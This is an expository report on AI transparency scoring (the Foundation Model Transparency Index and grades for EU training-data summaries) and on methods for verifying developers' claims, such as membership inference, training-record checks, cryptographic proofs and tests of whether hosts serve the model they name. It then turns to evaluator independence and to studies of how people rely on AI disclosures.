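The first two editions used the same 100 indicators. In the 2025 edition, 55 are new, 36 are modified and only nine are unchanged. The team also made some rules stricter. A company could once earn a point for any clear description of several capabilities, even an incomplete one. It now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained the model for after pretraining. A company could therefore lose the point while disclosing the same information as in 2024.

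The team also changed how it collected information. In 2023 it relied on what ten companies had already published. In 2024 it asked companies for reports, and the 14 that sent one disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. These disclosures account for much of the rise to 58. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) notes that the share of contacted companies that agreed to report fell from 74% to 30% in 2025, and that the team had to write nearly half the reports itself.

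Most of the 17-point fall in the average score between the 2024 and 2025 editions came from a change in which companies were scored. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell only six points, from about 55 to 49. Four new companies (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) replaced some of those scored in 2024, and they averaged under 22. Changes among the nine varied widely, with IBM gaining 31 points and Mistral losing 37.

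Specific omissions are better evidence of a decline than the averages, because stricter grading can't explain them. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed that its training data held 1.2 trillion tokens, and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power. In 2025 neither company gave the corresponding information for its newer model.

No 2026 edition seems to have appeared by early December 2026, and the models in the 2025 edition, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, are now out of date. Wan and colleagues expected the EU requirement to publish training data summaries to raise scores from 2026, and they had aligned their data indicators with the EU template. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra suggests a modest improvement, since it would probably pass the indicator on crawling but still fail those on licensed sources and languages.

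### Grades for the EU summaries

The Index covers a company's openness in general, so it can't show how well a developer filled in the EU form. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) built a framework to assess this in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. They divided the form into 242 small questions, or metrics. For example, the field for a developer's name and contact details has four metrics, one of which is whether the contact address is more specific than the company's general one.

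Each metric belongs to one of six dimensions. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness make up a summary's transparency score, while accessibility and comprehension make up its usefulness score. An evaluator gives each metric 1, 0.5 or 0 and multiplies this by a weight for importance. Each metric about the list of large public datasets has a weight of 20, and the metric for whether the document has a date has a weight of 1. If one dataset-list metric and the date metric were the only two, a summary with a date but no list would get 1 point out of 21, or about 5%. Scores exclude metrics that don't apply, and the percentages become grades from A+ to F.

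Blankvoort and colleagues searched for published summaries in January 2026 and found four, plus a Microsoft document with a similar structure:

| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Swiss AI) | 92.9%, A | 97.1%, A+ |
| Bielik (SpeakLeash) | 88.0%, B+ | 71.1%, C+ |
| Bria 3.2 (Bria AI) | 87.0%, B+ | 94.7%, A |
| SmolLM3 (Hugging Face) | 82.5%, B+ | 86.0%, B+ |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 33.3%, D | 24.5%, F |

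Swiss AI did best because it followed the template closely, filled in every field and stated when a section didn't apply. It lost a few points for including irrelevant information. SpeakLeash lost points for referring readers to outside papers instead of describing its public datasets in the summary.

Microsoft's document was sparse, its section numbers didn't match the template, and the part about user data was missing. In the field for stating whether public data was used, Microsoft instead wrote that it follows all relevant laws on personal information. The low grade may be a little unfair, because Microsoft titled the file "Data Summary" and never presented it as the summary that EU law requires. Blankvoort and colleagues graded it because a reader looking for the required summary could easily mistake this file for it.

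The overall grades depend partly on how the evaluators combined the sections. The paper describes the overall score as an average of the section scores. But Bielik's section scores for transparency average 93%, while its overall transparency score is 88%, so the evaluators probably pooled all the weighted metrics, which gives sections with more weight a larger influence. With a simple average, Bielik would have scored higher than the 92.9% that earned Apertus an A, though the order of the five models would stay the same.

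A developer with little to disclose can also score well. Bria AI trained its model only on licensed data, which the form has very few questions about, and got full marks for transparency in six of the eight sections. The score is a reasonable measure of how well Bria filled in the form, but it doesn't mean that a reader learns more about Bria's data than about Apertus's.

All these grades predate the large developers' summaries. In January the team found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. Under the team's rules, OpenAI's later summary for GPT-6 Astra should lose points on two heavily weighted metrics, which require a link to every large public dataset and an explanation of how the developer selected the parts it used.

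Grading can also improve the documents. Blankvoort and colleagues contacted the developers of the four labelled summaries. Only the Apertus team had replied by the time of writing. It confirmed the problems and promised to take them into account in its next summary. The evaluators also said the summaries were hard to find and the template's free-text answers were hard to compare. They recommend that the EU's AI Office host all the summaries in one place and provide an online form with more structured questions.

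### IEEE 7001, STREAM and the AI Agent Index

A single total score can hide that a disclosure works for one reader but not another. IEEE 7001, an engineering standard for autonomous systems, avoids this by defining separate testable levels of transparency for different groups, including users, the general public, safety certifiers and accident investigators. For users, a low level requires a manual, while a higher one requires a way to ask the system why it just did something. The contract assistant might therefore reach a high level for reviewers but a low one for an investigator who needs a record of past decisions. However, the higher levels for users mainly concern explanations of single outputs, which don't show what the assistant missed.

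STREAM, which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed in 2025, is a standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities, beginning with chemistry and biology. It lists what developers should report so that outsiders can judge how rigorous a test was. It is narrower than the Transparency Index but requires much more detail about each test, so a developer can satisfy the Index's indicator on risk evaluation and still omit information that STREAM requires.

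The AI Agent Index is mainly a catalogue of the design, capabilities and safety measures of individual agents, such as coding assistants and programs that operate a web browser. It found that developers publish plenty about what their agents can do and much less about safety. The index is closer to what the contract team needs because it covers products that people use, rather than the companies or models behind them.

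### Whether any score covers sensitivity to settings

None of the Transparency Index's 100 indicators covers how much a model's results change with its settings. The closest four are for disclosing the numerical precision of the model the developer serves, a default system prompt, a policy for naming and retiring versions, and a change log. A developer could earn all four points without testing its model at more than one setting.

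The change-log indicator no longer distinguishes between companies, because all 13 passed it. It also doesn't require companies to report the measured effect of each change. A stricter indicator requires them to publish the code and prompts that let outsiders repeat the developer's capability tests. With these, anyone could change a setting and measure the effect, but only AI21 Labs and IBM had published them.

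The EU framework covers training data, not settings. STREAM probably comes closest to covering sensitivity to settings, since it includes a description of how developers configured and prompted the model for a test, but describing one configuration doesn't show how much the results would change under others.

An indicator for sensitivity would be easy to write. It could read, "Does the developer report how much its main test score changes when it changes the most influential setting?" To pass, the developer would have to name the setting and report the score for at least three values. A statement such as "Results may vary with configuration" would fail. The software firm's hypothetical range of 74% to 85% across five wordings would pass if the firm published each wording and its score.

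### Objections to scoring

Every indicator in the Transparency Index is worth one point, so publishing a model's weights counts as much as publishing its terms of use. A topic's influence on the total score also depends on how many indicators the team wrote for it. Data acquisition has 12 indicators, three times as many as the policy on how the model should behave.

Giving each of the 15 topics the same weight, however many indicators it has, changes the ranking only slightly, as the last column of the main table shows. Amazon moves ahead of Google, Meta ahead of DeepSeek, and xAI narrowly ahead of Midjourney, but no company moves by more than one place. Weights matter much more to a reader with one particular concern. Anthropic came fourth overall even though it scored only 3 of the 34 points for the resources that go into a model, so if the software firm wants to know about data, it should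 look at the data scores and ignore the total.

Blankvoort and colleagues do use weights, but they chose the weights themselves. They concede that they did not involve copyright holders, civil society groups or regulators in testing the framework, and that developers may dispute what matters most. A novelist would probably give most weight to the list of websites, while the contract team would care more about languages, so no set of weights suits both. But both projects publish detailed results, so readers can apply their own weights.

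A harder objection is that scores reward companies for the effort they put into filling in forms. The seven companies that wrote their own reports for the Transparency Index averaged 54 points, and the six whose reports the Index team wrote averaged 25. IBM's answers closely follow the format of the sample answers that came with the indicators. Wan and colleagues accept that effort considerably influences scores, and offer two explanations for the gap. Companies that write their own reports can disclose facts nobody else could have found, and they may be more open in general.

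They have some evidence for the second explanation. Six indicators depend on things that are public by nature, such as released weights or code, so a well-written report gives no advantage on them. The companies that wrote reports passed 4.6 of these on average, and the others passed 3.5. All 13 passed the same two, so the averages on the remaining four were 2.6 and 1.5. That difference is still sizeable, though proportionally smaller than the one in total scores, and 13 companies are too few to show how much of the gap comes from paperwork.

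Filling in forms has some value if it adds new facts. Some companies first disclosed how they protect their model weights from theft in response to the Index's questions, and eight of the 13 companies now pass that indicator. Some of these facts may appear only in a company's report to the Index, not in the model's documentation, so a buyer has to know to look there.

Critics can also object that some disclosures earn points without helping anyone. Wan and colleagues agree that this happened in earlier editions. They tightened the rule because they no longer think a company deserves a point for describing its language model as capable of "text generation". But a pass-or-fail grade still ignores differences in detail. In 2024 AI21 Labs reported training on 768 graphics processors of one type and 2,048 Google chips. In 2025 it reported about 1,500 processors, roughly 60% from Nvidia and 40%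 from Google, and this less precise answer did not change its score.

Some scoring rules give points for admitting ignorance or inaction. A developer that rents computing power can pass an indicator on energy use by explaining that it doesn't have the figure and naming the provider that does. In 2024 a company could earn the point for describing its filter for harmful data by reporting that it didn't filter. Both rules make sense for measuring openness, because a clear "no" is useful to a buyer. But under these rules a high score isn't evidence of responsible development, and customers may think it is when a company advertises its score.

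The EU framework has a similar weakness. In the section on the document itself, which covers details such as format, date and version, Microsoft's file for Phi-4 got 87.04% for transparency, the same as the summary for Apertus. On public data sources, the Phi-4 file scored 3.7% and the Apertus summary scored 100%. Readers can see this difference in the section scores, and the weights keep it visible in the overall grade. Counting every metric equally would have brought the two documents' overall grades much closer together.

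Readers may also question the scorers' independence. The two Stanford institutes behind the Transparency Index have partnerships with Google and IBM, and one of the lead researchers took a job at Google in October 2025. Wan and colleagues disclose this and state that the partnerships had no effect on the scores, that the scores were final before the researcher left, and that a colleague reviewed his work. Readers who doubt IBM's score of 95 can check its answers against the rule for each point, which is a better safeguard than these assurances.

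## Checking whether disclosures are true

A disclosure can get full marks for completeness and still be false, because the graders see only what the developer wrote. To verify a disclosure, someone has to check it against evidence that doesn't rest on the developer's word. How well this works depends on the claim. A customer can test whether a hosting company serves the open-weights model it advertises for less than a dollar, but nobody can show that a developer's list of training sources is complete without the developer's help.

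### What the developer used and what it left out

The software firm says it tuned the contract assistant on 12,000 listed contracts. An inspector would want to know whether the firm really used these contracts, and whether it used anything else. Shen and colleagues call the first question precision and the second recall.

The inspector can check precision by sampling. If 100 contracts picked at random from the list all turn out to have been in the tuning data, it is unlikely that more than about 3% of the list is invented (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

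Recall is harder to check because there is no list of undisclosed material to sample from, so the inspector has to guess which of the world's texts to test for. A novelist can test for her own book, but even if a thousand authors did so and found nothing, the developer could still have used someone else's. A developer also has more reason to leave out data it used than to claim data it didn't, since it usually gains more by hiding a pirated library.

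### Guessing from a model's behaviour

Membership inference is the attempt to work out from a model's behaviour whether a text was in its training data. Training on a text raises the probability the model gives to that text, and the basic test relies on this effect. The tester runs the text through the model, records the probability of each token given the ones before it, and averages the negative logarithms of these probabilities to get the loss. If the loss is below a chosen threshold, the tester guesses that the text was in the training data.

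Suppose the model gives the four tokens of one phrase probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.6, and the four tokens of another 0.4, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2. The losses are 0.38 and 1.51, so with a threshold of 1 the tester would guess that only the first phrase was in the training data. But the first phrase might be "governed by the laws", which any model that has learned from contracts can predict. More elaborate tests try to correct for this. One subtracts a second model's loss on the same text, and another divides the loss by the text's compressed size.

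In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tried five tests of whether a text was in a model's training data. They used the Pythia models, whose training data are public. They scored each test by the chance that it ranks a random training text above a random text from outside the training data, so guessing would score 0.5. For the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, the basic test scored 0.516 on Wikipedia articles and 0.506 on medical papers. None of the five tests scored above 0.6 on any kind of text except computer code.

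Part of the reason is that developers usually train large models on each text only about once, among billions of others, so a single text has little effect. Texts also overlap. On average, about a third of the seven-word sequences in Wikipedia articles outside the training data also occurred in it.

Weak tests produce many false positives. Suppose 50 of the software firm's 500 benchmark contracts leaked into a model's training data, and a test flags 40% of the leaked contracts and 20% of the others. Its discrimination would be about 0.66, better than most of the results above. It would flag 20 leaked contracts and 90 clean ones, so more than four in five of the contracts it flagged would be clean.

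*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) examines whether better tests would help, using more than 4,000 models trained for the study, with up to a billion parameters. The method compares the tested model's loss on a text with the losses of 128 other models, about half of them trained on that text, to judge whether it looks more like the losses of the models that had the text or of those that didn't. Under realistic training conditions, discrimination never reached 0.7, and for the largest model it was only 0.553.

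Repeating the training data made it easier to detect. Discrimination rose from 0.620 to 0.744 when Hayes and colleagues trained a small model twice on half the data instead of once on all of it. The contracts in a small tuning set may therefore be easier to detect than a web page if the firm trained on them several times. But the novelist can't use this method, because it requires training 128 imitations of a commercial model.

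Testing many documents together also helps. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) argue in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* that membership inference works on language models only when many documents are tested together. If a test has a discrimination of 0.55 on single articles, averaging its scores over 100 articles would raise that to about 0.90, provided the scores are independent and follow a bell curve. A newspaper with a large archive can therefore use such a test more effectively than an author with one book. But averaging also magnifies any other difference between the newspaper's articles and the comparison articles.

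### The missing comparison

A court would want to know how often a test wrongly indicates that a developer trained a model on a particular text. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that nobody can measure this for a large commercial model. Measuring it would require training the same model again without the text, and outsiders have neither the data nor the money to do that.

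Researchers have often used texts published after a model's training data ends as examples of text the model wasn't trained on. But newer articles mention newer events, so a test may only be detecting an article's age. Duan and colleagues think this explains much of the success reported in earlier work. Articles from just before and just after the end date are more alike, but the developer may have collected articles from their source years earlier, in which case neither group was in the data.

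An author could instead compare the published text with a version that was never published. Zhang and colleagues illustrate how this can fail by imagining that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could equally have chosen Leo Osborne. A developer then removes every excerpt of the novels from its training data. The model will still give "Harry Potter" a much higher probability than "Leo Osborne", because the web is full of reviews, encyclopedia articles and fan pages about him. The comparison would therefore wrongly indicate that the developer had trained the model on the novels.

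Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that tests also often flag examples that closely resemble the training data. A developer accused in court could discredit the test by showing that it flags examples the developer never used.

### Planted random markers

Zhang and colleagues propose making a valid comparison possible by planting random markers before anyone collects the data. A publisher might draw a string at random from a list of 1,000 and hide it in the code of a web page, where readers are unlikely to see it. Later the publisher measures the model's loss on all 1,000 strings and ranks them from lowest to highest. If the marker had no influence on the training data, it is equally likely to have any rank. The chance that it is among the *k* lowest of *N* strings is then at most *k*/*N*, or 1% for the ten lowest of 1,000. This limits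 the false positive rate without any retraining.

The guarantee holds only if the publisher chose the marker at random and nobody copied it onto other pages. A poor rank doesn't prove that the developer left the page out, because the developer's cleaning software might have removed the hidden string, and a marker that occurs only once may have too little effect to detect. The publisher also needs the model's token probabilities, which many services don't provide. Markers can't help the author of a book that is already in circulation.

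Zhang and colleagues also accept two other kinds of evidence. A publisher can watermark its text by slightly favouring words from a secret random list, then check whether a model's output favours the same words. It can also show that the model reproduces a long, distinctive passage, which is unlikely to happen by chance. But models can assemble a passage from altered copies, so a match shows that the wording reached the model but not which copy it came from.

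### Estimating proportions from a tokenizer

OpenAI says the official EU languages have "substantial representation" in GPT-6 Astra's data. Outsiders can sometimes roughly quantify such statements by examining the model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Many developers publish their tokenizers, even for closed models, so that customers can estimate costs.

Developers fit a tokenizer to a large sample of text. The procedure starts from single bytes, merges the most frequent adjacent pair into a new token, and repeats this tens of thousands of times. Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024) realised in *Data Mixture Inference* that the order of the merges contains information about the proportions of different kinds of text in the sample.

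Imagine a tokenizer fitted only to English and German, with these invented counts per million characters:

| Pair | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| "th" | 30,000 | 5,000 |
| "en" | 10,000 | 40,000 |

If the tokenizer merged "th" first, "th" must have been at least as common as "en" in the whole sample. With *a* as the English share, and counting in thousands, this means

30*a* + 5(1 − *a*) ≥ 10*a* + 40(1 − *a*)

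so *a* is at least 0.64. Every later merge adds more inequalities, some of which set an upper limit. Hayase and colleagues use linear programming, a standard way of solving many such inequalities at once, to find the proportions that fit best. They allow small violations because their own text samples differ from the developer's.

For tokenizers trained on known mixtures of five languages, the estimates were typically off by a few hundredths of a percentage point. For mixtures of sources, such as books and web pages, the typical error was a little over one percentage point. For published tokenizers, the method estimated that GPT-2's was trained on data that was 99% English, GPT-3.5's on data that was 63% computer code, and GPT-4o's on data that was 39% non-English text.

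These figures describe the tokenizer's training data, which may differ from the model's. Meta, for instance, copied the first 100,000 merges of Llama 3's tokenizer from GPT-3.5's. A tokenizer trained on plenty of German is some evidence that the developer planned for German users, but the contract team can't use it to determine how much German text the model was trained on.

### Checking a training record

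If the developer cooperates, an inspector can examine the training itself. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes that the developer hand over a record of the training data in the order it was used, the code, the settings and the checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training.

The main test relies on a model having an unusually low loss on a batch of data just after training on it, an effect that then fades. Each checkpoint should therefore do best on the data that came immediately before it. Testing 1% of the data is enough to see this pattern, and the new checks take about 1.3% as much compute as the original training. The developer also has to calculate the random order of the data from the data themselves, so that changing a single document would change the whole order. This makes it hard to invent a dataset afterwards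 that fits the finished model.

In experiments on a small model, the method could detect when the developer had skipped even a small part of the data it claimed to have used. Undeclared data were harder to find, because the inspector can't measure the loss on texts it hasn't been given. The inspector can instead repeat a segment of the training, from one checkpoint to the next, and check whether the weights match. This exposed additions as small as 5% to a single segment, but could miss a modest amount of data added to only a few segments. Choi and colleagues concede that their method can't yet detect copyright violations. The developer must also trust the inspector with its data, weights and code.

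In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) address much of this by recording evidence during training. Their software stores compact fingerprints of the weights and the data at every update, and replays a random 1% of the updates to confirm that the declared data produce the recorded result. People with the resulting certificate can check whether the developer used a particular text. For a model with two billion parameters, training took up to 19% longer and needed up to 11% more memory. The software also reliably caught undeclared additions that the statistical test by Choi and colleagues missed.

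Small additions are still hard to detect. If the software replays 1% of updates, it has a 95% chance of catching at least one of 300 false updates, but only a 1% chance of catching a false update when there is just one. A 100,000-word novel is roughly 130,000 tokens, and each update in the experiments by Choi and colleagues used almost 500,000, so a whole novel could fit into one update. The method also depends on a checking program that runs on the developer's own computers, and Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't alter or imitate it.

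*OVIG* (2026) instead relies on a committee to check randomly chosen parts of the training run after it has finished and the provider can no longer change its record. This works only if most of the committee is honest, and it doesn't keep the data private if there is a dispute.

### Cryptographic proofs and their cost

A developer could use a zero-knowledge proof to establish facts about its training without revealing the data. It first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the data and weights without revealing them. It then computes a proof that the declared training steps, applied to the committed data, produce the committed weights. Anyone can check the proof, usually within seconds.

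Computing the proof is the slow part. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), proving one fine-tuning step for a model with 3 to 13 billion parameters takes two to four minutes on a data-centre graphics processor, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. That might be practical for the software firm. In batches of 16, its 12,000 contracts make 750 steps, which would take 25 to 50 hours to prove. But if the same ratio held for a three-month pretraining run, the proof would take 250 years on the same hardware.

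Xia and colleagues mention some less demanding options. Special hardware can let customers verify which program it ran, but they have to trust the chip maker. Several providers can also repeat the same computation and settle any disagreement, which works if at least one is honest.

A valid proof covers only the committed files, not the developer's description of them. If a file labelled "licensed contracts" contains pirated ones, the proof will still pass. A proof of fine-tuning also doesn't cover the data used to train the original model. *ZKPROV* (2025) addresses the labelling problem by having an authority, such as a hospital, authenticate the dataset first. The developer then proves that its model is tied to that dataset.

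The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes another design, ZkAudit. The developer first commits to its data and weights and proves that it trained the model on that data, and auditors can then request further calculations. In principle, the novelist could use this to find out whether her book was in the data without the developer revealing the data. The developer would still have to pay for the original proof.

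### Whether a service runs the model it names

The easiest claim about settings to check is that a hosting company serves an open-weights model unchanged. The customer can run the published weights and compare the answers with the company's. Comparing single answers doesn't work, because the same configuration can give different answers from run to run. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) therefore compares samples of many answers.

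They send each prompt to the service about ten times and collect the same number of answers from the reference weights. For any two answers to the same prompt, they count the positions at which the text is identical. If both samples come from the same model, an answer should resemble the other sample about as much as its own. They measure the difference as

average similarity within the reference sample + average similarity within the service's sample − 2 × average similarity between the samples

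If these averages were 12, 14 and 10 matching positions, the result would be 6. The tester then repeats the calculation many times on two samples that both come from the reference weights. If those repeats rarely produce a result of 6 or more, the service is probably running something else.

In trials with known changes, such as coarser numerical precision or a watermark, the test detected the change in a median of 77.4% of attempts. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit from 32-bit precision. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints, each of them one company's service for one of four Llama models, in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights. All four of Perplexity's endpoints failed, as did three of Amazon's, while every endpoint from Azure, Deepinfra and Together passed. Each test cost less than a dollar. (Liang co-founded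 Together AI, which the paper discloses.)

Some of the differences were large. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model differed from the reference weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model, did. But a failed test doesn't show the cause, which could be lower precision, a watermark or a badly implemented setting, and it doesn't prove that the answers are worse. On programming tasks, the size of the difference correlated only moderately with the gap in accuracy. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed a change that could affect the answers, and one of them, Together, reported using lower precision and still passed.

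*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) warns that a dishonest host might recognise the test's unusual prompts and send them to the genuine model, or use a cheaper model for only some requests. In response, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, propose a method that sends each prompt only once and can use ordinary user questions. The tester generates many answers to the same question from the reference weights, scores every answer by how predictable its words are to the reference model, and finds where the service's answer ranks. If the models are the same, the ranks are spread evenly across many questions. With the same number of requests, this method detected substitutions more often than the earlier test in every setting Zhu and colleagues tried.

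Both methods need reference weights, which customers don't have for a closed model. As Gao and colleagues point out, customers can still compare a service's current answers with its earlier ones. If the software firm saves a set of answers on the day it measures its error rate, it can test later whether the service still behaves the same way. Customers who made this comparison regularly might have noticed Anthropic's hosting faults in 2025, but they could not have used it to check whether the service matched its description in the first place.

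A cryptographic proof could show that an answer came from a particular committed model, even a closed one. Xia and colleagues list an earlier system that took almost 15 minutes to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model, and a newer one, from the vendor Attestable, that handles 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-parameter model on a single graphics processor. At that speed, proofs of individual answers could soon be practical, but the company running the model would have to agree to provide them.

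### Repeating a test

A stated limitation is usually a test result, so the natural way to check it is to repeat the test. The software firm reports that the assistant missed 15 of 150 liability caps in scanned contracts, or 10%. Suppose the manufacturer marks 150 caps in its own scans and finds that the assistant misses 30, or 20%. The standard error of the difference is about four percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain a ten-point gap.

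The firm's statement could still be true, because the manufacturer's scans may be worse or its reasoning effort lower. To check whether the firm reported its result honestly, someone has to run the firm's own contracts in the same configuration. Running fresh contracts instead tests whether the result holds for other customers. An outside evaluator should ideally do both, and should choose the fresh contracts only after the firm has frozen the version.

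Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, build this order into a cryptographic proof. The developer commits to its weights, the auditor then chooses the test texts, and the developer proves how the model scores on them without revealing the weights. Proving the parts of the calculation they measured took 41 to 59 seconds for models with just over a billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The proof could confirm an error rate, but it doesn't show how the developer trained the model. For the contract assistant, the AI company would have to produce the proof, since the software firm doesn't have the weights.

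Outsiders already repeat some published tests. For example, Cursor reran a coding benchmark and Opus 4.8 Max scored 14 points lower, though Cursor sells a competing model. Outsiders need the developer's permission, and often its staff's help, to test unreleased models or models without their safeguards. The developer can require a say in what they publish as a condition of access.

### What outside evaluators may publish

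Citing two people familiar with the talks, Reuters reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought considerable control over what outside reviewers publish (summarised in Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). Both companies feared for their trade secrets, especially with reviewers who work inside the company and might later take what they learn to a rival. Two ideas under discussion were to have company staff watch the reviewers and to ban reviewers from working at two AI companies at once.

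The demands conflicted with both companies' recent promises. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that reviewers should be free to publish their main findings unedited, and OpenAI made a similar promise a few days later. According to the two sources, both companies still wanted strict control on 5 October. One of them said Anthropic's talks with some reviewers had apparently progressed by 8 October.

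Anthropic replied that reviewers it has already worked with choose their own methods and decide what to publish. It keeps the right to review and approve reports from new firms while those firms learn how its models work. OpenAI said it doesn't want to approve whole reports. It usually removes confidential details, and reviewers may say so if the cuts are large.

The concern about trade secrets is reasonable, since someone working inside a company may see its training methods and unreleased models. But protecting those secrets doesn't require a right to approve the whole report. If a company can remove two of ten findings, readers can't tell whether it removed secrets or failures, and the remaining eight may give a false impression even though each is true. OpenAI's approach is better for readers because they at least learn that something large is missing. It would be better still if reviewers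 could disclose every cut and describe its subject, and if an independent person settled disputes over what counts as secret.

Money can also affect independence. Anthropic is paying its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, which is Accenture's AI arm. When it announced the arrangement, Anthropic admitted that this isn't how it should work. An evaluator that depends on a developer for both access and income has two reasons to be cautious about reporting bad news, even if it is completely free to publish.

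### The checks side by side

The table lists the main checks. Each can close the enforcement gap only if somebody has the duty and the budget to run it.

| Claim | Available check | Access needed | What stays unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer trained on a particular text | Membership inference, or a random marker planted beforehand | The model's token probabilities | Use of most single texts published without a marker |
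| The developer used the data it lists | Comparing the training record with saved checkpoints | Data, weights, code and checkpoints | Whether the developer had the right to use the data |
| The list of training data is complete | Repeating parts of the training, or a certificate made during training | The developer's cooperation, and trust in the inspector or the checking program | Small additions |
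| The data have a certain share of German or code | Analysis of the tokenizer's merges | The tokenizer and sample texts | The shares in the model's own training data |
| The firm tuned the model only on the committed files | Zero-knowledge proof of every step | The developer's cooperation and about a thousand times the computing time | Whether the files match their description, and what the original model learned from |
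| A host serves an open-weights model unchanged | Model equality testing or the rank-based test | The reference weights and ordinary access to the service | The cause of any difference, and very small changes |
| A closed model has not changed since a certain date | The same comparison with saved answers | Answers collected on that date | Whether the model matched its description on that date |
| The system fails at a stated rate | Independent replication | The original test items, fresh items and the exact configuration | The rate on kinds of input that nobody has tested |
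| An outside evaluator's published findings are representative | Comparing the full report with the published version | The unedited report | Whether the company removed secrets or failures, if the full report stays confidential |

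## Whether disclosure helps people work with AI

Even a complete and accurate disclosure helps the contract team only if it changes what the reviewers do. The argument that it will has four premises:

1. People read the disclosure.
2. They understand it well enough to act on it.
3. They rely on the system appropriately, following it when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong.
4. As a result, the person and the system together make better decisions.

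Researchers have tested all four, though rarely in the same experiment and mostly with systems that are now old.

### Why people have to adjust case by case

Appropriate reliance on AI means avoiding both overreliance, which is accepting a wrong output, and underreliance, which is rejecting a right one. Reliance isn't the same as trust. *Understanding Collaboration between Professional Designers and Decision-making AI* (Ogawa, Okafuji and colleagues, 2025) describes trust as a belief about what the AI can do and reliance as acting on its advice. For example, a reviewer with a deadline may distrust an AI assistant and still accept everything it marks.

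Suppose an AI is right on 80 of 100 cases, and its user, working alone, gets 70% of cases right, whatever their kind:

| What the user does | Correct decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Follows the AI every time | 80 |
| Takes over 20 cases at random | 78 (64 + 14) |
| Takes over exactly the 20 cases the AI gets wrong | 94 (80 + 14) |

The user does the same amount of work in the last two rows. A warning that only makes people more suspicious leads to the result of 78, while one that directs them to the right cases can lead to the 94. So if people in an experiment trust an AI less after a disclosure, that alone doesn't show that the disclosure helped.

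### Whether people read disclosures

Only about a third of the end users in the Berkeley survey had ever opened a model card. Professionals seem more interested. *Hello AI* (Cai, Winter and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with 21 pathologists before, during and after they saw an AI's predictions about prostate cancer. Besides the reasons for a particular prediction, the pathologists wanted to know from the start what the system was good and bad at, what its designers had optimised it for, and what point of view its predictions reflected, much as they know, when asking for a second opinion, which colleagues grade strictly.

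However, people don't always read the documentation they say they want. About half of the 23 designers, researchers and product managers whom Liao and colleagues interviewed had read some documentation for models they worked with. Some struggled to digest it, and participants often described reading it as worse than talking to a data scientist.

Most experiments can't show whether people would read a disclosure by choice, because the researchers put it in front of them. Employers can also put a disclosure in front of their staff. *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants* (Cai et al., 2021) describes a later study in which 20 pathologists went through a set of slides before using a prostate cancer assistant, then got a short reminder each week for eight weeks. The manufacturer could easily arrange something similar for six reviewers, but a company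 with millions of customers can't.

### From reading to understanding

Cai and colleagues found that the usual performance figures didn't help the pathologists decide how to work with the AI. One reason was that the pathologists didn't know their own error rates on the same kinds of cases, so they couldn't tell when the AI was likely to do better than they would.

The team therefore compared the AI with general pathologists. One of the AI's main advantages was in distinguishing the two lowest grades of cancer, where pathologists sometimes choose the higher grade by mistake. The slides therefore advised pathologists who were unsure between grade groups 1 and 2 to consider the AI's suggestion carefully if it suggested group 1. In feedback after the study, the pathologists said this advice was the most useful part of the slides.

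The same comparison would help the contract team, who might ignore the assistant on scans if they knew only that it misses one liability cap in ten there. If a tired reviewer misses one in five, and the two make their mistakes independently, together they miss only one cap in 50. In that case, the reviewers should read the scans themselves and use the assistant as well.

The slides also described the amount and type of training data and the qualifications of the pathologists who had labelled it. With the AI's help, participants agreed more often with specialists and worked faster. However, the study compared work with and without the AI and didn't vary the slides, so it doesn't show whether the slides, or their information about training data, contributed to these improvements.

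Asking people whether they understood a disclosure is a poor way to find out. In the study by Liao and colleagues, six participants had little experience of designing with AI. Five of them skipped looking through several examples of the model's output, yet three of the six said they understood the model well. Of the other 17 participants, two skipped that step and two said they understood the model well. The less experienced group therefore checked less and was more confident, though these numbers are small.

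People may understand a disclosure and still not work better with the AI. In *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) used familiar analogies to explain a system's accuracy figure. The analogies made the figure easier to understand, but this didn't necessarily lead to better reliance or team performance.

### What a single accuracy figure does

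*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) tested whether a model's stated accuracy affects how much people trust it. In the study, 1,994 people predicted the outcomes of 40 speed dates. They made a guess, saw a model's prediction and could then change their answer. Some were told nothing about the model's accuracy, while others were told it was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% on earlier data. Everyone saw the same predictions.

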